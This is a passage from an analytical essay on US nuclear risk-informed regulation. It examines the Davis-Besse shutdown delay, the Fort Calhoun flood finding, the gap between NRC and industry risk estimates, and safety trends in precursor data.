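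On 21 November the staff sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The NRC had issued only one such order, in 1987, after it discovered control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. About a week after the draft was sent, the NRC told FirstEnergy about it and asked whether the company could do anything to avert the order. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, to run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, and to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle blew out. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials considered the measures "window dressing". The staff did think the operator would make a difference, but they learned after the decision that he would also have other duties.

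### The estimate, and what it left out

The staff estimated that a nozzle would break off about once in 50 years, and multiplied that frequency by FirstEnergy's figure of a 1 in 370 chance that core damage would follow. The result added 5.4 in 100,000 a year to the plant's core damage frequency, roughly doubling it. The guide's upper limit for a single change is an increase of 1 in 100,000 a year.

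The NRC did not send FirstEnergy a written assessment until a year later. It put the probability of core damage over the seven weeks at 5 in a million, a different figure from before, although simple multiplication gives nearer 7 in a million. Officials said the risk was acceptable because the situation was temporary. The guide's limit is a yearly rate, so a seven-week figure can appear to fall within it, as this one does, just because the period is short. The estimate was ten times the limit of 5 in 10 million suggested by NRC guidance on temporary relaxations. GAO's consultants suspected that some of the staff had confused a yearly rate with a probability over a shorter period.

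FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February and reported cracked nozzles on 27 February, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*. During the inspection, workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head. On 7 March they found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Acid from a leaking nozzle had eaten through all six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack. The NRC later estimated that it would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

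The 2001 calculation covered broken nozzles but not corrosion. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated the risk from both, as part of a retrospective calculation of how likely the plant's condition was to end in core damage. It put the chance of losing a nozzle at about 1 in 100 a year, half the staff's original figure. The chance that the corroded steel would give way during the year before the discovery was about 20 times as high, at about 1 in 5, mostly through small breaches.

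FirstEnergy's estimate was also too optimistic. After a large leak, the emergency pumps first draw on a tank and then recirculate water collected in a sump. Later in 2002 the company reported that paint and debris could have blocked the sump's screen, and that debris could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. Both faults dated from the plant's construction. For all three faults together, the NRC put the probability of core damage over the year at 6 in 1,000. Most of that, about 5 in 1,000, came from one sequence: a large breach of the head (3 in 100), a blocked screen (1 in 5), and a failure to maintain cooling despite the blockage (4 in 5).

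| Estimate | What it covered | Period | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC staff, 2001 | A nozzle breaking off | One year | 5.4 in 100,000 |
| NRC assessment, December 2002 | The same | Seven weeks | 5 in a million |
| Precursor analysis, head only | Cracks and corrosion | One year | More than 1 in 10,000 |
| Precursor analysis, all faults | Head, sump and pumps | One year | 6 in 1,000 |

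The last figure is more than 100 times the first, but the missing corrosion explains only part of the gap. It is fairer to compare the estimates for the head alone, where the later one was at least 1.9 times the earlier. For somebody living nearby, however, the combined figure is what matters. Spread evenly over the year, it comes to about 1 in 1,300 for seven weeks, compared with 1 in 200,000 in the NRC's assessment.

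Lochbaum (2004) went further in *U.S. Nuclear Plants in the 21st Century*, arguing that the extra operator would have been futile because he would have turned on a safety system that did not work. That claim is too strong. The precursor analysis put the chance of a blocked screen at about 3 in 100 for a hole the size a lost nozzle would leave. Although the analysis assumed that the high-pressure pumps would fail once they began to recirculate water from the sump, they could still have injected water from the tank before that.

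### What the investigators found

The NRC's Inspector General, who audits and investigates the agency from within, reported on 30 December 2002. The chairman, Richard Meserve, reproduced the five findings in his reply, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve 2003):

- A wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown drove the delay "in large part".
- The 31 December deadline had no scientific basis, which left the staff struggling to defend it.
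- The NRC appeared to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant.
- The head of reactor regulation said he had never meant to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis, although the relevant staff and lawyers had all agreed to it.
- The staff had documented a strong case for the order, then dropped it without fully understanding FirstEnergy's measures or recording their reasons.

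Meserve, writing for all the commissioners, accepted only part of the last finding. He said the expert staff had unanimously agreed that running the reactor until 16 February raised no significant safety concern, and that the nozzle cracks fell within the range they had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to blame them for corrosion they had not known about.

He was right about the nozzles. His defence is weaker on the corrosion, because a 1994 internal NRC memo had concluded that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head. The agency did not treat this as urgent because some analyses suggested the damage would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. FirstEnergy later concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

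The charge of a financial motive is harder to judge. George Mulley of the Inspector General's office told ENR, an engineering magazine, that he stood by the report but that it did not say the staff had sacrificed public health and safety. GAO found nothing in the records to support or refute the charge, partly because the NRC had documented so little of its deliberations.

GAO criticised how the NRC reached its decision, though it did not necessarily question the decision itself, given what the NRC knew at the time. The staff had used guidance written for another purpose, applied it loosely, relied on a faulty estimate and never calculated how uncertain that estimate was. Officials disagreed about how much the estimate had influenced the decision. Some said they had relied largely on it, one said he had ignored it, and another had wanted a shutdown because the data were too limited for any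 good estimate. GAO asked for specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, but the NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient.

FirstEnergy shares the blame. In a 2006 settlement with the Justice Department, it agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay. Such false information would also have undermined a decision based on fixed rules.

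### A flood finding at Fort Calhoun

Fort Calhoun stood beside the Missouri River north of Omaha. In 2010 NRC inspectors found that its flood defences fell short of its licence, which required protection up to 1,014 feet above sea level. The plant relied on stacking sandbags on top of its floodgates to reach that height, and the inspectors did not believe the sandbags would hold.

The Omaha Public Power District, which owned the plant, disagreed about how much this mattered. Lochbaum summarised the district's argument in an interview, *David Lochbaum* (Gavett 2012), saying that the flood was unlikely and that the plant had been that way for 20 years. In October 2010 the NRC nevertheless graded the finding yellow, the second most serious of the four colours. Yellow means that a fault has added between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year to the CDF. For a milder grade, the owner would have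 had to show that the increase was below 1 in 100,000.

Lochbaum described the flood as a one-in-a-thousand-year event. If so, a yellow grade implies that the flood would damage the core between one time in 100 and one time in 10. If the true figure is one in 20, the added risk is 5 in 100,000 a year, which is yellow. If the owner could show that the flood comes only once in 10,000 years, the added risk would fall to 5 in a million a year, which is white. The grade can therefore depend on the frequency of a flood that nobody at the plant has ever seen, and twenty years without one is far too short a record to determine that frequency.

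The NRC insisted on repairs. The owner installed flood barriers and watertight doors, and in early 2011, while checking its defences, it found unsealed openings in outside walls below the licensed flood level. That summer the Missouri surrounded the plant for weeks. Lochbaum said that with the old defences much of the safety equipment would have been under water, and that because of the NRC's action all of it was available during the flood. He did not claim that the old defences would have led to a meltdown.

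He probably overstated the margin by which the repairs saved the equipment. He said the flood was higher than the plant had been ready for in 2010 and that its old protection stopped about five feet short, which would put that protection at around 1,009 feet. The river peaked below that level, at just under 1,007 feet, though water might still have come in through the unsealed openings, depending on their height. The reactor had also been shut down for refuelling since April, so its fuel was giving off much less heat than it would at full power. The flood shows that the NRC was right to take the hazard seriously, but it did not test the repairs under the conditions for which the NRC had required them.

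### Would fixed rules alone have done better?

A fixed rule seemed to cover the Davis-Besse case. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel or the other parts that hold the cooling water under pressure. If workers found such a leak, they had to shut the reactor down within 36 hours. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. But the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown under the rule, and nobody could get that proof without shutting the reactor down.

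The staff therefore based their draft order on a potentially hazardous condition, which required a judgement about risk but not proof of a violation. Without that judgement, and with the same demand for proof, Davis-Besse would probably have run until its planned shutdown at the end of March, six weeks longer than it did. A regulator willing to infer a leak from the evidence of the other six reactors could have shut it down in December or earlier. The result under fixed rules depends on how much proof the regulator requires, and the NRC was reluctant to order shutdowns even before it adopted its risk-informed policy.

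Another fixed rule, the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute on leakage from unidentified sources, gave false reassurance. From 1999 the rate at Davis-Besse was between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, at least twice its earlier level, but inspectors did not pursue it because it was well under the limit. The nozzle that did the damage probably leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute. Workers had to clean boric acid out of the containment building's air coolers 28 times in about two and a half years, and rust repeatedly appeared in the radiation monitors' filters. In 1999 NRC inspectors described the problem as a "distraction to plant personnel".

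The risk-informed inspection system that began in 2000 made it easier still to overlook these signs. Inspectors' reports could now discuss only issues of more than minor significance, so they stopped mentioning the leakage, which removed a record that might have alerted someone else. The plant received only green grades until the discovery. This supports the complaint that inspectors who saw a problem could no longer simply act on it, although the same inspectors had written about the leakage under the old system without acting on it.

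French regulators used fixed rules much more effectively. Worried about nozzle cracking, they required operators to remove the insulation and inspect the nozzles at every refuelling, and more often once any sign of a crack appeared. The cost of repeated inspections led the operators to replace the heads. Such a rule would very likely have exposed the leak at Davis-Besse years earlier, without any risk estimate. The American rules had no such requirement, and the NRC's own staff found in 2001 that the existing inspections could not detect the cracks.

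At Fort Calhoun, fixed rules alone could have produced the same repairs. The flood level was already part of the licensing basis, so the NRC could enforce it without satisfying the backfit rule. Under a purely deterministic system, the owner's argument that the flood was unlikely would have been irrelevant. But the plant had lacked proper flood protection for the previous 20 years despite the requirement. The risk estimate helped the NRC decide that this shortfall deserved a serious response, and let it answer the owner's argument with its own estimate of the probability. A yellow grade also brings more inspections, which a plant's managers want to avoid.

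Lochbaum blamed the Davis-Besse decision on "deficient risk assessments" and cited it as a reason to stop making decisions with flawed studies. He still wanted to keep PRA, and recommended using it to close gaps in the rules as well as to reduce burdens. People who defend risk-informed regulation can reply that the NRC misused its own method. The evidence favours them on this narrow point, because anyone who had followed the guide would have refused the extension. The staff thought the plant failed at least four of the guide's five conditions, and the estimate was more than five times the limit.

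This does not fully answer the watchdogs, because the guide did not rank the five conditions, say what should happen when a plant failed one, or explain how much weight the calculated risk should carry. Senior officials could approve the delay whether the calculated risk was favourable or not. A licensee with money at stake will always have a reason to press them to use that discretion.

Lochbaum gave another example of the same weakness in the estimates. In April 2001 workers at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota found damage in one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators. The NRC let the reactor run three days beyond the usual seven, partly because the other generator was unlikely to fail independently at the same time. The owner later discovered that incompatible fuel and lubricating oils had damaged both. The calculation was reasonable for independent failures but, as at Davis-Besse,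 it omitted the failure that had actually happened.

### What a fair sample would look like

Davis-Besse and Fort Calhoun show that a risk estimate can help justify a delay when nobody knows the plant's true condition, and can strengthen the case for a repair when the fault is plain but its importance is disputed. But cost may explain part of the difference in the NRC's firmness, since Davis-Besse involved an unscheduled shutdown and Fort Calhoun mainly involved doors and barriers.

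The two cases provide almost no evidence of how often either effect occurs, because both became famous for what happened afterwards. If FirstEnergy had found cracked nozzles but no cavity, few people would remember the seven-week extension. The NRC also let the second reactor at D.C. Cook in Michigan run past the same deadline, until mid-January, partly because it had been shut down for about a month that autumn. Hardly anyone cites that decision for or against risk-informed regulation.

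Fort Calhoun was just as unusual. In the 12 months to June 2011 the NRC issued hundreds of safety findings, according to a count by the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. All but 13 were green. Of those 13, eleven were white, one was red, and one, presumably Fort Calhoun's, was yellow. A study of whether the grades weaken enforcement would have to look mainly at the green findings. One of these was that the South Texas plant's testing list omitted 26 switches that operators would need to shut the reactors down from outside the control room.

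The NRC's precursor programme provides a convenient list of serious cases. An NRC summary counted 14 precursors in fiscal year 2002, five of them expected cases involving nozzle cracking. But the list is not a fair sample either, because it includes only plants where something went wrong. It would miss both the relaxations that did no harm and the repairs that prevented trouble.

A better study would draw decisions at random from the NRC's files, regardless of what happened next. NRC officials told GAO that they made about 1,500 licensing decisions a year using the same process as at Davis-Besse. Suppose 15 of those were permissions that the NRC would have refused after a sound analysis. A random sample of 100 would miss all 15 about one time in three, and a sample of 300 about one time in 30. For each decision, researchers would record what the staff first recommended, what the risk estimate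 was, whether the estimate changed the outcome and in which direction, and what inspectors later found at the plant. They would need better records than the NRC kept in November 2001. They would also need a matching sample of inspection findings, with the first and final grade of each, and a set of similar decisions from before 1995 for comparison.

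## How far regulator and industry risk estimates differ

When a licensee asks for a relaxation, it calculates the added risk itself and the NRC reviews the calculation. When inspectors find a fault, the NRC makes its own estimate of the added risk, and the licensee can answer with a lower one. In both cases, a low estimate saves the licensee money. This incentive can affect the result even if nobody cheats, because analysts set many of a PRA's inputs by judgement, and a licensee has more reason to pay for a second look at an assumption that makes its plant seem dangerous than at one that makes it seem safe.

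How much the author matters depends on how close the number is to a limit. Suppose the NRC's estimate for a proposed change would be eight times the licensee's. Under the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the disagreement would have these effects:

| Licensee's figure for added CDF per year | NRC's figure | Effect of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 8 in 10 million | None: the increase is very small either way |
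| 5 in 10 million | 4 in a million | The plant's total CDF now affects whether it qualifies |
| 2 in a million | 1.6 in 100,000 | The NRC would not normally consider the request |

Donnie Harrison of the NRC's staff likewise told an advisory subcommittee in August 2017 that precision matters less if an estimate is orders of magnitude from the limit, according to the NRC's transcript. When an estimate was close to the limit, he wanted to know how much benefit the licensee was getting from the precautions it claimed credit for.

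### Ten serious findings

In 2017 Lochbaum compared NRC and industry risk estimates for ten yellow and red findings since 2000. On average, the industry's estimate was 12.7 per cent of the NRC's. For the ten most serious events of 1969 to 1979, the average was 11.8 per cent. Those older events come from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents*, a study for the NRC that the industry then reanalysed. Lochbaum concluded that the gap had narrowed only "a smidgen", although analysts now had better models and decades more data.

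His own figures show that the gap narrowed considerably. The ten older events include Three Mile Island, which both sides put at 100 per cent because the core had melted. The ten average 11.8 per cent, for a total of 118, so the nine other than Three Mile Island average 2 per cent. On this measure the gap fell from about fiftyfold to about eightfold, which is still wide enough to move a request across a limit, as the table shows.

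The average also hides a great deal of variation. Lochbaum (2015), in *Atomic Speedometers*, had listed twelve comparisons:

| Finding | NRC's figure as a multiple of the owner's |
|---|---|
| Oconee, backup shutdown system | 2 |
| Indian Point 2, steam generator leak | 4.3 |
| Browns Ferry, cooling valve (high case) | 4.4 |
| Palo Verde, emergency pipes left empty | 6.6 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, flood protection | 6.9 |
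| Fort Calhoun, electrical contactor | 7.1 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped generator part, Unit 1 | 12.5 |
| The same accident, Unit 2 | 15.6 |
| Fort Calhoun, flood protection | 38 |
| Monticello, flood protection | 40 |
| Browns Ferry, cooling valve (low case) | 100 |
| Watts Bar, flood protection | 779 |

Three of the four widest gaps concern floods. Browns Ferry appears twice, apparently because one side gave a range. The figures warrant some caution because Lochbaum put the Palo Verde gap at a factor of 6.6 in 2015 and only a factor of 2 in 2017, without explaining the change.

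He compared the owner's PRA to a car's speedometer and the NRC's model to a police radar gun. The analogy is imperfect because a radar gun measures speed, while the NRC's risk estimate is calculated, like the owner's. If the two estimates differ widely, at least one is badly wrong, but the gap doesn't show which.

### What selection can explain

Lochbaum's sample makes the gap look wider than it is. A finding is rated yellow or red because the NRC's risk estimate is high, sometimes because the fault was serious and sometimes because the NRC overestimated the risk. Faults whose risk the NRC underestimated mostly ended up green or white, so they are missing from the sample. Even an unbiased second estimate would therefore usually be lower than the NRC's.

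A simple model shows how much lower. Suppose the true risk increases from all inspection findings are spread around 1 in a million a year, with a standard deviation of one decade (a factor of ten), so about two-thirds lie between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. The NRC and the licensee each estimate every increase without bias, but with independent errors that have a standard deviation of half a decade (a factor of about three).

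The variance of the NRC's estimates, in squared decades, is 1 from real differences plus 0.25 from error. Error therefore accounts for a fifth of the variance and, on average, a fifth of the distance between an NRC estimate and 1 in a million. The NRC's estimates for findings it puts above 1 in 100,000 average 1.6 decades above 1 in a million, or about 4 in 100,000. A fifth of 1.6 decades is 0.32, a factor of about two, so the true increase is typically around 2 in 100,000, as is the licensee's estimate.

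On these assumptions, selection produces a twofold gap but not an eightfold one. The licensee's estimate should also be higher than the regulator's in about a third of findings. It was not higher in any of Lochbaum's ten findings, which would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

Selection alone could produce an eightfold gap if each side's errors had a standard deviation of a factor of ten, as large as the real differences between findings. The gap would then not imply industry bias, but errors that large would make a single estimate a poor guide to whether a finding should be green or yellow.

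Other selection effects may also have widened the gap. If a licensee persuades the NRC to lower its figure below the yellow limit, the case drops out of the sample. A licensee that accepts the NRC's figure has little reason to produce its own.

When licensees choose which relaxations to request, however, selection tends to make the industry's risk estimates too low. A licensee that requests only changes whose added risk its PRA puts below 1 in a million will tend to include some whose risk it has underestimated. With the same spread and errors as before, the true increase would typically be about 1.5 times the licensee's figure. This modest error would occur even if the licensee were entirely honest.

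### Where the two sides part

*Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), written by the NRC's research director, describes the dispute over the older events. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had concluded that Oak Ridge overestimated the frequency of severe core damage by a factor of 30. The institute reached its lower estimate by counting reactor operating years up to 1982 but none of the dangerous events after 1979, and by allowing for the expected effect of repairs made since the accidents.

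Counting recent years but leaving out recent events lowers the estimate, regardless of how good the original was. Taking credit for repairs is reasonable when estimating how safe plants have become, but Oak Ridge was studying how close they had come to accidents before. The industry also objected on the merits, saying that Oak Ridge's event trees did not reflect the plants' actual equipment and that operators deserved more credit for improvising.

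After this and other reviews, Oak Ridge lowered its range from 1.7 to 4.5 in 1,000 a year down to 1.3 to 3.5 in 1,000, a cut of less than a quarter. The PRAs published by then averaged about 3 in 10,000. Minogue thought the two sets of results were consistent if the three worst events, including Three Mile Island, were left out on the assumption that repairs had prevented a recurrence. Leaving them out favored the PRAs, because a model is most likely to miss the worst surprises.

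By 2017 the NRC had its own computer model of every operating plant. These models grew out of two sets of simplified event trees from the early 1980s, according to the NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*. Some in the industry consider the NRC's models too pessimistic. NRC staff told the agency's Office of the Inspector General, according to its *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017), that licensees' models were generally more detailed, but that the lack of detail in the NRC's models did not necessarily raise their risk estimates. The staff said the differences came largely from each side's assumptions about conditions and inputs.

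If the staff are right, the eightfold gap may not apply to ordinary relaxations. Grading a finding often involves unusual questions, such as whether workers could have repaired a broken valve in time, and the answers can change the result by a factor of ten. A request to test a pump less often relies mostly on the standard model and years of test records. The NRC also checks its models against the licensees' and examines the differences. This should keep their estimates closer on routine matters, but it makes the NRC's models less independent, and the two sides can agree because both have left out the same thing.

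In 2016 NRC staff considered replacing the agency's models with the licensees'. They estimated that this would cost between $6.5 million and $16.9 million in the first year, compared with $5.4 million for keeping the agency's own. The industry preferred to send only its results. The NRC refused to consider this because it would not be independent if it accepted licensees' numbers without checking them. In January 2017 one licensee nevertheless asked the agency to grade findings with the licensee's model whenever the two models differed significantly and the licensee's was more detailed and had been peer reviewed.

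### Sister plants

Two plants built to the same design should have similar risks from failures inside the plant. In his 2000 report, Lochbaum looked for pairs whose estimated risks differed. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, runs Sequoyah and the newer Watts Bar, which share a Westinghouse design. TVA calculated one core-damage accident in 26,525 years at Sequoyah and one in 3,030 years at Watts Bar. It later revised the Watts Bar estimate to one in 12,500 years.

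On the original figures, Watts Bar was 8.8 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident. Lochbaum wrote "nearly 10 times" in the body of his report, which is reasonable, but "about 13 times" in the summary, which does not follow from these figures. He took Sequoyah's figure from a 1998 document and Watts Bar's from a 1994 one, so he may not have compared the plants at the same stage of analysis.

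The recalculation cut the ratio to 2.1. It also brought Watts Bar's estimated risk just within the NRC's goal of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years, and Lochbaum suggested that TVA had met the goal by changing numbers on paper. TVA's revision may have been correct, since analysts often start with pessimistic guesses and refine the ones that most affect the result. But if they recheck only the assumptions that raise the estimate, it will fall even when every correction is sound, because the errors that lower it stay in the model.

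Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas are reactors built from the same blueprints. At Callaway, the most likely cause of core damage was a burst pipe flooding Room 3101, which contains electrical equipment. Wolf Creek has a Room 3101 with similar contents, but its owner calculated that a flood there was ten times less likely to cause core damage. For a small pipe break, the estimates differed twentyfold. These differences are more troubling than the one between Indian Point 2 and 3, neighbouring reactors in New York with different owners, whose total risk estimates differed by only 27 per cent.

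The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards replied that sister plants are not necessarily identical. At St. Lucie in Florida, the two reactors have different fuel assemblies, and one has many more control rods. Procedures and control-room layouts can differ too. The committee granted that the results also depend on who does the analysis and how. It did not explain why Room 3101 was rated ten times more dangerous in Missouri than in Kansas, so it remains unclear whether real differences between the plants account for the gap.

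### The Advisory Committee's other answers

The committee rejected most of Lochbaum's other charges but conceded several important points.

| Lochbaum's charge | The committee's answer |
|---|---|
| Analysts assume that plants obey every rule and have no design faults | Counting violations is misleading; about 8 per cent of design-basis violations had some safety significance in 1990, and 1 per cent in 1998 |
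| They ignore ageing | PRAs generally do not model it explicitly, but inspections and maintenance keep failure rates near the assumed values |
| They assume the reactor vessel cannot fail | They treat failure as very unlikely, with good reason |
| They assume workers make few serious mistakes | False; many experts think operators get too little credit, though human error remains a large uncertainty |
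| They calculate no consequences and ignore spent fuel | Many PRAs do calculate consequences; fuel-pool accidents should be assessed too |
| PRAs have no minimum standards | Agreed, but engineering societies and the NRC were writing them |
| The public can see only outdated summaries | Agreed; the NRC should correct this |

Both sides had reasonable arguments about human error. Lochbaum cited a study of 20 operating incidents by researchers at a federal laboratory in Idaho. Human performance accounted for over 90 per cent of the added risk in those incidents on average, compared with 5 to 8 per cent of the total risk in PRAs. These figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers studied incidents in which something had already gone wrong.

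His example from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania is stronger, and it shows that regulators can be too optimistic as well. Analysts working for the NRC assumed that workers would act as soon as the water in the spent-fuel pool reached 125 degrees Fahrenheit. Lochbaum, one of two engineers who challenged the study, pointed out that the workers had no instrument for reading the temperature. He said that the NRC kept the assumption anyway, and that the assumption lowered the calculated probability at least tenfold.

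The committee's answer on design faults applies to the average fault but not to the dangerous ones. Ashok Thadani, the NRC's research director, had told the commissioners in January 1999 that PRAs did not deal with design failures, which he called "a recognized weakness". He explained that a design fault is either present at a plant or not, so analysts cannot treat it as a random breakdown. The sump and pump faults at Davis-Besse were of this kind.

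Lochbaum also compared one PRA figure with operating experience. Boiling water reactors have a backup system that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid if the control rods fail. Susquehanna's owner estimated the system's chance of failing at 1 in 16,666. With 35 such reactors each testing it between monthly and quarterly, that implies one failure across the fleet every 40 to 119 years. Lochbaum found three reports of problems in less than two years. In two of them, both pumps were "inoperable", a regulatory term that covers equipment that might still have worked. In the third, workers dismantling the Big Rock Point plant in Michigan found that the system's discharge pipe had been severed for at least 13 years, which routine tests had missed. Three reports are too few to give a reliable failure rate. The committee said that comparisons with operating experience had found the owners' estimates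 sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

It also acknowledged that some PRAs were deficient, but called it "very doubtful" that anyone would use them in risk-informed decisions, because the NRC would examine a PRA more closely the more a decision depended on it. A year later, NRC staff used FirstEnergy's overoptimistic figure in the Davis-Besse decision.

### Standards, peer review and missing hazards

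The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first PRA standard in 2002, and later editions cover fires, earthquakes and floods. Outside engineers now check licensees' PRAs against the standard. In spring 2017 the NRC approved a quicker way to close the engineers' findings after the licensee has dealt with them, and the licensee does not have to submit closed findings with its application. NRC staff told the August 2017 meeting that they were observing some of these reviews and would audit a sample of the others.

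This is an improvement on 2000, when one owner could define core damage differently from another. It also means the NRC sees fewer of the weaknesses that reviewers found. A standard mostly specifies what analysts must consider, so two teams can both comply and still disagree about how often a river floods, although the committee had expected a standard to make results depend less on the team.

The totals in the early PRAs were also incomplete. The committee conceded in 2000 that many did not treat fire, or accidents during shutdown, as thoroughly as other risks. When licensees built detailed fire models to adopt NFPA 805, they often found that fire contributed as much to core damage frequency as all the equipment failures and pipe breaks combined. The industry has argued that the fire methods overstate the risk, and in May 2017 it asked the commissioners for a plan to make PRAs more realistic.

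Including fire in a risk model can change how the risk increase from a relaxation is classified, as well as the plant's total risk. In a hypothetical example, testing a diesel generator less often adds 0.5 in a million a year to the CDF in a model without fire. If fires that cut off outside power add another 0.7 in a million, the full increase is 1.2 in a million a year, which no longer counts as very small.

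Earthquake and flood risks are harder to estimate because the worst events are too rare for good statistics. Many licensees have no detailed earthquake model and add a deliberately high allowance instead, and few have a full model of river or coastal flooding. Loss of outside power is a standard starting event in a PRA, so the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear miscalculation* exaggerated when it said that analysts assume tornadoes won't cut off a plant's outside power. The hard part is estimating how often an extreme event happens and how much it disables at once. Two teams that agree about every pump in a plant can still get results a hundred times apart because they disagree about river flooding.

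### Who can check the numbers

Public access to PRAs has improved much less than PRA standards have. The committee warned in 2000 that people might not trust decisions based on analyses they could not see. People can now read a licensee's application and the NRC's evaluation of it, but normally not the PRA itself. The application gives the PRA's totals and describes any open review findings.

The NRC usually doesn't hold a licensee's full risk model. In 2017 the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported industry fears that proprietary calculations could leak if the agency held these models, though NRC managers said they regularly protected such information. The agency generally withholds its own plant models from the public because it considers them sensitive.

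The main exception is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of a two-reactor plant, which extended to the consequences for the public and used information the licensee volunteered. In 2000, the committee hoped for such an assessment of every plant. Without one, outsiders can compare the two sides' totals, as Lochbaum did, but can seldom find the assumption that makes one total eight times the other.

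## Plant safety data and the judgement of NRC staff

Outsiders can rarely check the calculations in a PRA, but they can count how often things go wrong at plants. By most counts, problems are less frequent than they were in the 1990s, so a large general rise in risk looks unlikely. It is much harder to tell whether the relaxations left plants less safe than they would otherwise have been, because so much else changed in the same years.

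### Why a clean accident record proves little

US reactors ran for about 2,500 reactor-years in the quarter-century after 2000 without damaging a core. Like the 25 accident-free years of the invented fleets described earlier, this record is little help in judging risk. At an average CDF of 2 in 100,000 a year, the expected number of core-damage accidents would have been 0.05 and the chance of none 95 per cent. At double that CDF, the figures would have been 0.10 and 90 per cent.

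Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 51 per cent. A fleet of 95 reactors would have to run for nearly 1,600 years without an accident before its record favoured the lower rate by 20 to 1.

### Near misses

The NRC's precursor programme covers less serious events, and its analysts calculate how much closer each fault or disturbance brought a reactor to core damage. A fault counts as a precursor if it added at least 1 in a million to the probability of core damage. The faults at Davis-Besse added many times that amount. Some disturbances have to meet a higher threshold.

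*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reports ten precursors in 2024 and 74 in the decade from 2015, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Neither the number of precursors nor the total risk from them showed a statistically significant trend. Hunter saw no sign that risk-informed programmes were having a "cumulative impact" on risk. The NRC released the next edition, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report*, in June 2026.

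The decade is useful to study because flexible outage times and the equipment rule spread mostly during those years. But the test can detect only a large change. Suppose the analysts had found 30 precursors in the first five years and 45 in the next five. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten, and the NRC calls a trend significant only if chance would produce it no more than one time in 20. Precursors could therefore have become 50 per cent more common without the NRC reporting a trend. Hunter took the lack of a significant increase as a sign that licensees' risk management and the NRC's oversight were working, but these numbers are not enough to support that conclusion. The total risk is even less informative, because two losses of outside power account for about 65 per cent of it.

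Precursors had also increased between 2000 and 2002, just after the NRC introduced its new oversight system. Some of these precursors were the cracked nozzles described earlier. NRC staff found no significant adverse trend in industry safety through fiscal year 2004.

The emergency diesel generators are more worrying. Hunter counted 16 precursors involving diesel failures in 2022–2024, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history, set in 1990–1992. Six of the ten precursors in 2024 involved a diesel or the ventilation for its room. The rise is not statistically significant over the decade, but licensees are now allowed to keep diesels out of service for longer or test them less often.

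Less frequent testing could produce such a rise. Suppose a hidden fault in a diesel adds 6 in a million a year to the CDF while it lasts. If a test reveals the fault after one month, it has added 0.5 in a million to the probability of core damage and does not count as a precursor, but after three months it has added 1.5 in a million and does count. Hunter does not make this connection. Where inspectors' findings contributed to precursors, he mostly blames inadequate procedures and poor follow-up of known problems. To settle the matter, somebody would have to check whether the plants with failed diesels had lengthened their test intervals or outage times.

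The precursor reports also offer some evidence about enforcement. After a diesel failed at Sequoyah in 2023, the NRC proposed a grade above green, then decided that the licensee had committed only a minor violation, which it could not directly link to the failure. The precursor analysts nevertheless calculated that the failure had added 10 in a million to the probability of core damage at one reactor and 5 in a million at the other. The share of precursors that came from inspection findings above green fell from 69 per cent in the decade to 2016 to 51 per cent in the decade to 2024. The fall could mean that licensees are making fewer serious mistakes, so that more of the remaining precursors are bad luck, or that the NRC has become less willing to blame a licensee for a failure.

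### Most of the improvement came before 2000

The industry makes the stronger claim that risk has fallen and that risk-informed regulation helped. Its main document is NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), which Uhle was still citing in 2025. Most of the figures below come from that document. The rating for 2025 comes from Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

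| Measure | 1980s | About 2000 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns a year, whole fleet | 285 in 1988 | About 90 | 44 in 2018 |
| Output as a share of the maximum | 62.7 per cent in 1980 | 91.1 per cent | 93.4 per cent in 2018 |
| Reactors in the NRC's top performance category | – | About 75 per cent | All at the end of 2019; 90 of 95 for 2025 |

The output figures for 1980 and 2000 are median capability factors. The 2018 figure is the average capacity factor, a slightly different measure.

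About four-fifths of the fall in unplanned shutdowns had happened by 2000, when most risk-informed relaxations were new or did not yet exist. Shutdowns fell by two-thirds in the 12 years to 2000 and by half in the following 18. Mark Thaggard, who directed risk analysis in the NRC's research office, describes much the same pattern in *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*. The office examined 51 measures of safety. Eight had improved, including the frequency of unplanned shutdowns and of losses of outside power. One, the time it takes to restore outside power, had worsened, and 32 had neither improved nor worsened. Thaggard concluded that plants had continued to become safer since 2000, but by less than in the 1990s.

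This timing makes it hard to credit risk-informed regulation with most of the improvement. It also makes it harder to argue that the policy reversed the improvement.
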